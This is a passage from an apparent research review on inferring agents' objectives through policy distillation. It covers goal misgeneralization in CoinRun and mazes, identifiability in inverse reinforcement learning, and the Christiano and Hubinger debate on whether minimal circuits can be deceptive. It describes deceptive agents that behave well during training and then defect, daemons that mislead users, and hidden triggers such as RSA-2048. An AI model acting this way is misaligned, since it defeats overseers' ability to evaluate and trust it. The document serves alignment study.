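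Researchers usually infer an objective from a policy by assuming a particular planner. Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path through a 20-by-20 grid. One was that the agent was heading for some square, with occasional random moves, and the other was that a fixed rule picked each move from the type of cell directly ahead. They scored each explanation by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the path, which is also the length of the path's description under that explanation. Paths that went reliably to the place where the goal used to be scored 14.1 as goal-seeking and 30 as rule-following, so the goal-seeking description was less than half as long. Paths that wandered randomly from unfamiliar starting points scored 72 as goal-seeking and 69 as rule-following.

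This comparison could identify a wrong goal because the researchers had fixed the planner and the list of possible goals in advance. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a sensible list is hard for a larger environment, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

### Simple environments with complicated policies

A student may have to be large even when the reward, the environment and the planner are all simple. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed an environment in which the state is a single number $s$ from 0 up to 1, and the agent has two actions. The next state is

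$$f(s,0) = 2s \bmod 1, \qquad f(s,1) = (2s + 2^{-H}) \bmod 1,$$

where "mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part, and $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. The reward is 1 whenever $s$ is at least one half, minus a small charge for action 1.

The best policy is easiest to see when $s$ is written in binary. Doubling $s$ moves all its digits one place to the left and drops the first. The reward depends on the first digit, so the best policy brings as many ones as possible to that place. Apart from occasional carries, action 1 flips the digit that moves into place $H$, and action 0 leaves it unchanged. The best policy is therefore to take action 1 if digit $H+1$ is 0, and action 0 if it is 1.

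With $H = 4$, the fifth digit changes every 1/32, so the best action alternates across 32 intervals. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $H$ is 100 and there are $2^{101}$ intervals, or about $2.5\times10^{30}$. Dong and colleagues prove that the number of pieces a policy needs to get even 92% of the best return grows exponentially with $H$. If a network has a fixed number of layers, its width would also have to grow exponentially with $H$.

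However, the policy can be written as a very short program, because it only has to read one binary digit. A recurrent student could double the number $H$ times and check the result, reusing the same few weights. The recursive and flat networks for the zigzag curve in the theory section differ in size in the same way. The feedforward student would be enormous because of the restriction on the type of student, while the objective behind the policy would be a preference for numbers above one half.

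Such environments are not especially rare. Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments whose dynamics had at most four straight pieces, with a planning horizon of ten steps. In 8.6% of them, the best policy had more than 100 pieces. When they used a generator designed to produce more fluctuation, the best policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7% of environments.

In one environment, the best policy had 765 pieces, and a DQN with 16,384 hidden units did not come close to the best return after a million episodes. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that the network could not represent the solution. But a single layer of that size can produce up to 16,385 pieces, far more than the policy requires, so training may have failed instead. Planning three steps ahead with a learned model of the environment brought the return close to the best possible. In more realistic robot tasks,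 Dong and colleagues found no case where a large enough network could not reach the best known performance.

Allender, Arora and colleagues prove a stronger result, which covers networks of any shape, in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*. In their environments, the state is the memory of a small computer that checks a claim by asking random questions. The agent supplies the answers and earns a reward only if the computer accepts the claim. The rules are compact and the reward depends on a single bit. Yet under a widely believed assumption in complexity theory, no circuit of reasonable size computes a policy that earns even a modest fraction of the best return in all of these environments.

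A short program could find the best answers by trying every possibility, but it would take far too long. The second inequality therefore holds for programs but can fail badly for networks, whose size depends on the planner's running time as well as its length. A large student is weak evidence of a complex reward, even if researchers could rule out every smaller student.

### Two objectives in CoinRun

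The best-known agents with an unintended objective come from CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023, *CoinRun*) trained such an agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 others with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, which is weak evidence that it was seeking the coin. A crude program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got the coin 55.50% of the time, because the coin is often on the way.

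Armstrong and colleagues think the remaining 3.63 points come from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. The coin may still have had a small influence, since Langosco and colleagues' agent missed it somewhat less often than an agent that treats the coin as invisible.

On standard levels, "go right and avoid hazards" and "get the coin and avoid hazards" call for practically the same actions, so the smallest student is the same size for both, as in the corridor. It needs weights for jumping over lava but none for finding the coin.

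Moving the coin in the corridor makes the two objectives produce different behavior. If the coin can be in any of the ten cells and the agent in any of the other nine, there are 90 states. The one-number student still matches the agent that always goes right in all 90 states, but it matches the coin-seeker in only 45. A student for the coin-seeker needs two weights, a positive one for the coin's position and a negative one for its own. The two objectives therefore differ in complexity, but only a test with moved coins can detect the difference.

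Moving the coin in a few training levels can change which objective the agent learns. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agents went for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. In a maze version of the experiment, however, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent still used the usual corner as a guide unless the goal could appear in a fairly large region around it during training.

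### Separating states

In a separating state, two candidate objectives require different actions, as in a CoinRun level with the coin behind the agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a whole level as distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal, such as going right, falls more than $C$ short of the best return under the true goal.

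Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share after deployment, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose training only finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if

$$\alpha \le \varepsilon,$$

then one of the policies that training may find pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short under the true goal. With a tolerance of 2%, for example, an agent can ignore the true goal in every distinguishing level and still pass if these make up 1% of training.

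The same arithmetic applies to distillation. If a student has to match its teacher in 99% of test states, and only 0.5% of those states are separating states, where the objectives call for different actions, then the student can act on the wrong objective in every separating state and still pass. Researchers who want to learn about objectives should therefore report agreement on separating states separately.

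In experiments, the share of training levels needed to stop agents from learning a proxy goal varied with the task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in mazes where cheese was usually in the top-left corner. The agents learned to go to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. When the proxy was a dish that usually sat on the same square as the cheese, separating the two in 1% of levels was enough to stop agents from learning to go to the dish.

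An adversary can also find separating states without a list of all the candidate objectives. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used training methods in which an adversary looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, and the agent then trains on those levels. In the corner maze, all these methods produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of the original levels were distinguishing. The adversary still had to come across such levels, so when the original set had none, the methods worked only if it could create them by editing others. A similar adversary could search for states where a student and its teacher disagree most, which would be a much harder test than a random sample.

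An agent's choices in separating states may follow a simple pattern. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Some learned to reach only one object, such as a red cross, and others learned to reach a second one afterwards. The tests offered two objects at a time from 24 combinations of colour and shape, and each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs.

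The researchers gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability that the agent reaches object A before object B as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B))}}.$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted, for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, which object the agent would reach more often. So 24 scores summarise most of an agent's 276 preferences, although nothing in training required the preferences to be consistent. This is some of the best evidence that an objective can describe off-distribution behaviour more briefly than a list of actions can.

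Those scores would be hard to guess from the training task. Shape generally mattered more than colour in these mazes, but Langosco and colleagues found the opposite with an agent trained to reach a yellow line. It chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. An agent that learned diamonds first and crosses later may act just like one that learned only crosses when no diamonds are present. If a student is distilled in mazes that contain only crosses, its training data won't show the difference.

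### How much agreement is needed

A claim about a teacher's objective covers its behaviour in all situations, and the decisive one may be a state that nobody thought to test, such as a prompt with a trigger phrase. Any conclusion about the objective should therefore arguably wait until a student matches the teacher everywhere. But nobody can test every state, and the requirement can also distort the measurement, because the student's size may then mostly reflect the teacher's erratic moves in unfamiliar states, which have little to do with any objective.

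Testing only separating states takes much less work. If every test halves the remaining candidates, ten tests are enough to pick out one of 1,000 objectives. Armstrong and colleagues describe a case in which a single answer was enough. They used their own company's proprietary method to produce two candidate rewards from unlabelled CoinRun levels with moved coins, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person then picked the correct reward from two pictures. After further training on that reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

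The weakness of this approach is that it depends on the list of candidate objectives. Moving the coin in CoinRun does not show whether the agent is heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues had to build a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

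Testing which of two objectives the teacher follows doesn't require a student. One can put the teacher in a separating state, where the two objectives lead to different actions, and watch what it does. The student's agreement with the teacher in these states matters when someone uses the student's size to bound the complexity of a policy that includes the choice between objectives. Without that agreement, the bound may apply to a policy with a different objective.

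### What full agreement would leave open

Even a student that matched its teacher in every state would still have the same unidentified objective. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes two sources of ambiguity in inferring a reward from behaviour. Representational ambiguity is harmless. For example, multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes which policy is best. Experimental ambiguity arises when two rewards lead to the same behaviour in the environments observed so far but would lead to different behaviour in others, as with rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the right-hand end.

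More environments can remove the second kind. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how for agents that choose actions at random but favour better ones. Suppose the action probabilities $\pi(a\mid s)$ are a softmax of the agent's action values at temperature $\tau$, and $V(s)$ is the value of state $s$, including a bonus for randomness. The reward must then satisfy

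$$R(s,a) = \tau\ln\pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s')\mid s,a\bigr],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Any choice of $V$ gives a reward that fits the policy, so one number per state is left undetermined. Setting $V$ to zero everywhere gives $R = \tau\ln\pi$, which is a softer version of the trivial reward for taking one's own actions.

A second environment with the same reward but different transitions gives a second equation for $R$, with its own values. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, setting the two expressions equal gives $SA$ equations for $2S$ unknown values, one for each state and action. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine $R$ up to an additive constant. Cao and colleagues show that observing the agent under two different discount factors can have the same effect. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement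 Learning* (2022) gives a condition on the rank of such equations that is easy to check and also necessary.

The choice of environments matters more than their number. If every route through a maze crosses the same number of grey squares, we can't tell from the agent's route how much it values grey. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same features in different layouts. Feedback in one grid rules out fewer possible rewards than feedback in the other, and a reward learned in the first may fail in the second.

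Few environments may be needed if they can be chosen freely. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability* proves that a number proportional to $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ is enough, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed in the reward. With 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, that is about 17, ignoring constant factors. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose only among the environments available. Their method first cycles through all of them to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the ones that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. Their guarantee covers any new dynamics.

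These results are encouraging, but they assume an agent that works out a good policy for each new environment while keeping the same reward. A trained network with frozen weights may not do this. If the CoinRun agent gets stuck in a strange level, it may have a different objective or just be incompetent there. The results also assume a known planner, and adding environments does not remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. If the state includes a description of the environment, a reward for taking the agent's own actions can fit its behaviour in all the environments. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that eliminating ambiguity completely will never be realistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

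However, complete identification may be unnecessary. *Identifiability and Generalizability* also gives conditions under which behaviour in some environments is enough to train an optimal agent for a new one, even though the reward is still ambiguous. For example, predicting whether the CoinRun agent will fetch a coin on its left does not require knowing the exact value it places on each coin.

### Reading the objective from the network

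Another possibility is to look for the objective inside the teacher rather than in its behaviour. We would then not have to think of every separating state, but CoinRun gives reason for caution here too. The agents of Langosco and colleagues had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The two shared most of their layers. The critic seems a natural place to look for the objective.

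Across 950 images, the critic gave much higher values near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with the passable wall, it gave the highest value to positions just in front of the wall, where the coin had usually been. An agent that acted on those values would have stopped there or come back, but the actor carried on to the right every time. Inferring the objective from the critic would therefore have led to the wrong prediction, even though the critic was part of the same network and had helped to train the actor.

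Ordinary policy distillation copies only the actor, so the critic's preference for the wall doesn't count towards the size of the smallest student. A small student may be easier to inspect than its teacher, but it may match the teacher's actions for different reasons, like the students in the previous section that relied on a different cue. Any objective inferred from either network still has to be tested in states where it predicts different behavior from other plausible objectives.

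### An experiment that seems to be missing

Nobody appears to have published a study that distils an agent with a misgeneralised goal into smaller and smaller students. The closest study is probably *Neural Distillation as a State Representation Bottleneck in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which distilled several experts into one student. Each expert had learned to balance a pendulum on different levels, whose irrelevant features could be confused with the relevant ones. With experts from only four levels, the student picked out the relevant features, and with enough experts, it did as well on new levels as the individual experts. Distillation can therefore change which features a policy relies on, but the study did not test how this depends on the student's size.

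CoinRun would suit the missing experiment. One teacher could train on levels with the coin always at the end, and another on levels where the coin is moved often enough that the teacher learns to seek it. Researchers would distil both into students of decreasing size, first on standard levels and then on a mixture that includes moved coins. On standard levels, the smallest students that match the two teachers should be about the same size. On the mixture, matching the coin-seeking teacher should take a larger student if its objective makes its policy more complex.

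The most informative students would be those just too small to copy the coin-seeker on the mixture. If they still avoided lava and monsters but ran past the coin, shrinking the network would have replaced the agent's objective with a simpler one while leaving its skills intact. If they chased the coin but died more often, the objective would have taken less network capacity to represent than the skills. Either result would have to be checked for training failure as described earlier, because a student may also ignore moved coins if it saw too few of them.

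## Whether the smallest circuit can contain a goal of its own

Suppose researchers had found the smallest possible student for some teacher. A student with a goal other than the task would presumably need extra parts to represent that goal and to work out that doing the task serves it. If the smallest student has no room for such parts, its size would be evidence about its objective that no behavioral test could provide.

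In *Open question* (Christiano, 2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit (a network of logic gates) that solves a problem can be a "daemon", meaning a goal-directed system that solves the problem only because doing so serves some other goal. A daemon selected for accurate predictions might predict well as long as only good predictors are kept, then mislead its users once conditions change. Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit is never a daemon.

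His reasoning is easiest to follow for a circuit with separate parts. On input $x$, part $g$ works out whether solving the problem serves the goal, part $f$ solves the problem, and part $h$ does something else:

$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } g(x) = 1,\\ h(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If $g(x) = 1$ on every input the problem covers, then $f$ alone gives the same outputs with fewer gates, so the original circuit was not the smallest. The smaller circuit also has no way to stop solving the problem. Similarly, a corridor agent might check whether the corridor has ten cells, then go right if it does and left if it doesn't. In the nine original states the check always succeeds, so the smallest student omits the check and always goes right.

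The argument is harder to make when the gates that work out what serves the goal also help solve the problem, because removing them would spoil the solution. Christiano notes that in an extreme case the circuit could be cryptographically scrambled, and no efficient procedure could then turn it into a smaller one. A reader replied that the smaller circuit only has to exist, even if no one can find it efficiently. That is right, but proving that it exists is harder without an efficient way to construct it.

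### Problems that call for an agent

Readers of Christiano's question also proposed counterexamples. In one, a circuit has to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games, and a player uses the predictions to choose responses. The opponent knows that the later games will differ from the training games, so during training it deliberately plays a losing strategy whose best response is easy to beat. The circuit learns to predict this strategy, and the player wins. In the later games the opponent switches strategy, so the predictions fail and the player loses. If the circuit predicts the opponent by repeating the opponent's reasoning, the circuit contains an adversary.

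In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent could play rock throughout training. The smallest predictor would then always output "rock" and contain no agent. The counterexample therefore needs a game in which nothing smaller than the opponent's own reasoning predicts its moves. Christiano expected that any theorem would have to exclude problems with a goal-directed agent built into them.

Another counterexample involves no deception. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people mostly pursue things that used to help with that, such as tasty food and friends. A circuit that pursues food directly can be smaller than one that works out each time that eating leads to descendants, and it will keep pursuing food even where food no longer helps. Christiano agreed that the point was important and said his argument could plausibly cover only circuits that do the task as a means to something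 else.

For goals like the one for food, pressure towards small circuits can make the problem worse. If the coin in the corridor is always at the right-hand end, the smallest student that collects it moves right and ignores the coin.

### Hubinger's argument

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019), Evan Hubinger answers Christiano's question by arguing that the smallest circuit for a varied set of tasks may itself be a learning algorithm, which searches for a policy and then runs it. The policy it finds need not be small or safe, so the smallest circuit could be deceptive. Hubinger starts from a definition of a deceptive agent as one that behaves well in training in order to be selected. Such an agent has to keep checking whether training is over. An agent that simply does the task doesn't need that check, which is why one might hope that the smallest circuit is never deceptive.

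Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a set of tasks, each with its own states, actions and rewards, and let $V_T(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ on task $T$. The argument has two premises:

1. Among circuits whose average return over the tasks is at least $B$, the smallest, $\pi_{\text{learn}}$, works by searching for a good policy and running it.
2. On at least one task, $T_{\text{bad}}$, the policy it finds behaves deceptively in some state.

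Hubinger then merges the tasks into a single task, $T^*$. Its states are those of all the original tasks, kept separate. Each episode picks one of the tasks at random, starts in one of that task's starting states and follows that task's rules until the end. The expected return on the merged task is therefore the average over the original ones:

$$V_{T^*}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{T\in\mathcal{T}} V_T(\pi).$$

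A circuit earns at least $B$ on $T^*$ exactly when its average over the original tasks is at least $B$, so $\pi_{\text{learn}}$ is still the smallest circuit that does so. Because $T^*$ includes the states of $T_{\text{bad}}$, this circuit behaves deceptively in one of them. $T^*$ is therefore a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

A comment on the post points out that the proof uses no property of deception and would work for any predicate, meaning any condition that a policy either meets or fails in a given state. For example, the predicate could be "goes left", and there could be two corridors, one with a coin at the right end and one with a coin at the left. The smallest circuit that collects both coins goes left in the second corridor. Merging the corridors into a single task gives the unsurprising result that the task's smallest circuit goes left somewhere.

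According to the same comment, the proof doesn't use the assumption about search either. It needs only a set of tasks whose smallest circuit is deceptive on one of them. The converse is trivial, since a single task is also a set of tasks. Merging therefore shows that the open questions for a single task and for a set of tasks are equivalent, but it doesn't answer either. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be much more general, and said the discussion of search is there to make the premises plausible.

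For the first premise, he suggests tasks such as classifying an image given a set of labelled examples. With enough tasks of this kind, storing every answer takes more room than storing one learning algorithm.

The second premise depends on what the search finds. According to *Musings on the Speed Prior* (Hubinger, 2022), the fastest search favours the algorithms that are easiest to reach, which are probably simple ones. This is a worry because a short program can combine a simple goal with a powerful search. Most simple goals differ from the intended one, and a program with such a goal may still perform well in training in order to be selected.

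In *Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?*, Carauleanu (2021) suggests that a penalty on running time might constrain the inner policy too, since running it also takes time. In a circuit, the gates that run the inner policy count towards the total, so that policy can't be arbitrarily large. But the search might still settle on the first adequate policy that fits, whatever its goal.

Christiano later called Hubinger's argument reasonably convincing. He also asked whether selection for small circuits can itself cause deception, or whether the cause is always something else, such as an unsafe search inside the circuit.

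### Storing answers or searching for them

The most direct objection to the first premise extends Christiano's original reasoning: if the smallest circuit leaves out unnecessary reasoning, it should also leave out the search and contain only the result. A reader of Hubinger's post proposed a circuit that identifies the task and then runs the best policy for it. Hubinger replied that storing every policy takes too much room when there are many tasks. He would be surprised, for example, if there were a much better way to find the minimum of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function than gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill.

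Part of the disagreement comes from treating the smallest circuit as the fastest program. Commenting on Carauleanu's post, Christiano explained that a program can run very fast by storing a huge table and reading only the part it needs, whereas a circuit's size includes the whole table. He agreed that a table always beats learning on speed alone, but this does not make the table the smallest circuit.

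The size of a search also depends on whether one counts bits or gates. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally for outputs or plans that score highly on an objective represented inside it. They describe it as a compressed form of the policy it carries out, because it stores a way of finding good actions instead of the actions themselves. In their example, the list of turns through a long maze takes more bits than a program that can solve any maze. Training that favours short descriptions might therefore produce a general maze solver even from a single maze.

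Searching for a maze's solution can take a shorter program than listing the moves, but a far larger circuit. Suppose the maze has 100 by 100 cells and its solution has 5,000 moves. At two bits per move, the list takes 10,000 bits, while a maze-solving program might take 2,000. A circuit that outputs the list for this one maze needs no gates, because each output can be permanently set to 0 or 1. A circuit that searches by spreading out from the exit has to update 10,000 cells in up to 10,000 rounds, which takes a billion gates at ten gates per update.

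With enough mazes, searching takes fewer gates than storing the solutions. In a simple design, each stored solution adds about 5,000 gates, since roughly half of its 10,000 bits are ones and each of these needs a gate. Searching then takes fewer gates once there are more than about 200,000 mazes. Better designs would change these figures, but the table would still grow with every new maze while the search stayed the same size.

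Slow searches can lose this advantage. As *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* explains, a program that runs for $t$ steps can be turned into a circuit with at most about $t^2$ gates. A table that covers every $n$-bit input has $2^n$ rows, so a search that takes far fewer than $2^{n/2}$ steps needs fewer gates than storing the table row by row. For 60-bit inputs, this threshold is about a billion steps. For slower searches, the theorem does not settle which is smaller, because $t^2$ is only an upper limit. The smallest circuit may also exploit some regularity instead of searching or storing a table.

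Chess endgames show how large the difference between bits and gates can be. In another comment on Carauleanu's post, the writer gwern notes that tables of endgame positions take up petabytes, while the programs that compute them take up kilobytes, about a trillion times less. But such a program works by filling in the whole table, so a circuit that ran it before every move would need at least one gate per entry and would save little or nothing. If both length and running time mattered, gwern would expect a mixture, with the most common endgames stored and the rest computed as needed.

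Hubinger and colleagues also expected a penalty on running time to discourage search. They conjectured that the smallest circuit for a problem cannot be an optimiser, which is the opposite of the first premise that Hubinger adopted three months later. Yet their own model of training shows why variety might favour search. Training has a total effort $P$ to divide among $N$ situations, each of which needs a different policy. Building a search that contributes $x$ units of effort in every situation costs $f(x)$, so each situation receives

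$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N} + x.$$

One more unit of search is worthwhile when the number of different situations, $N$, is greater than $f'(x)$, the training effort needed to add that unit. If adding it takes 1,000 units of effort, it is worthwhile with 10,000 situations but not with 100. The model concerns training effort rather than circuit size, but the number of situations plays the same role as the number of mazes.

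### The same policy without a search

Trained networks may rarely face conditions that favour search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) argues that training works within a fixed amount of computation, for example 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications and additions each. Evaluating candidate actions uses computation that could run a better policy directly. If checking one candidate took 50 million of these operations, the whole budget would cover only 100 candidates. The post makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as random mazes. The recurrent Sokoban agent, which extends planned routes inside its memory, was trained on a similar kind of task.

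In the comments, John Wentworth defends a broader definition of search as any general method that takes in a problem and returns a plan. People often solve hard problems by breaking them into parts or using analogies, and they may compare few complete solutions. Under this definition, a network could search without listing many candidates, and the argument about computation would be weaker.

The smallest circuit can carry out the policy of an agent that searches, even if the circuit itself contains no search. As one reader pointed out about the game-playing counterexample, the circuit might store a compressed version of the opponent's choices instead of repeating the reasoning behind them, but the resulting moves would be just as harmful. The chess transformers trained on a search-based chess engine are a partial example, since they reproduce many of the engine's moves without searching.

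Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal structure, so behaviour that maximises some objective is not enough to make a system one. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it does not search for ways to do so. A teacher that searches and a student that has memorised the results could therefore act identically in every state, though only the teacher would be an optimiser. The student's actions could still be unsafe even though it does not search.

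### What carries over to distilled students

Christiano wanted to set aside problems that have an agent built into them, but distilling a teacher that pursues a goal is such a problem. If the teacher acts on an unintended goal in some of the distillation states, even the smallest student that matches it there must contain something that produces the same actions.

If the unintended behaviour never appears in the distillation states, Christiano's reasoning applies more directly. The comments on Hubinger's post describe an agent that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Checking the factors by long multiplication takes several million gates. If the factors never occur in the distillation states, the smallest matching circuit can leave out both the check and the harmful behaviour, so its small size would not be evidence that the teacher was safe.

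Real students are not minimal, so even a student may have room for something unnecessary. In a network whose last hidden layer receives 64 inputs and feeds 18 actions, one extra unit adds 83 weights, including its constant. If an earlier unit already detects a trigger, one such unit could be enough to change the chosen action. A student with 60,000 weights could easily have 83 to spare. The better reason to doubt that it contains a hidden trigger is that, as noted earlier, its training may include nothing from which it could learn one.

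Selection for size is also weak in most distillation experiments. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a fixed-size network, and researchers then choose the smallest network that succeeds among the few sizes they tried. Finding the true minimum would be much harder. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* notes that an efficient method for finding minimal circuit sizes would make private-key cryptography impossible.

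The number of weights also differs from the number of gates. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) distinguishes preferences for short programs, short running times, small circuits and shallow circuits, and its author does not fully accept Hubinger's proof. A fully connected feedforward student resembles a circuit because it uses each weight once per decision. A recurrent student reuses its weights, so it can run a longer search without becoming larger. Selecting for the fewest weights is therefore more likely to favour search among recurrent students than among feedforward ones.

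Hubinger's concern about learning inside a small circuit is most relevant to students that must handle many tasks. He cites work by Ortega and colleagues suggesting that a system with limited capacity and data from a single source can learn to learn without being explicitly trained to. The 2,084-weight drone controller adapts to whichever aircraft it is flying, but there is no evidence that it searches among policies or has a goal of its own.
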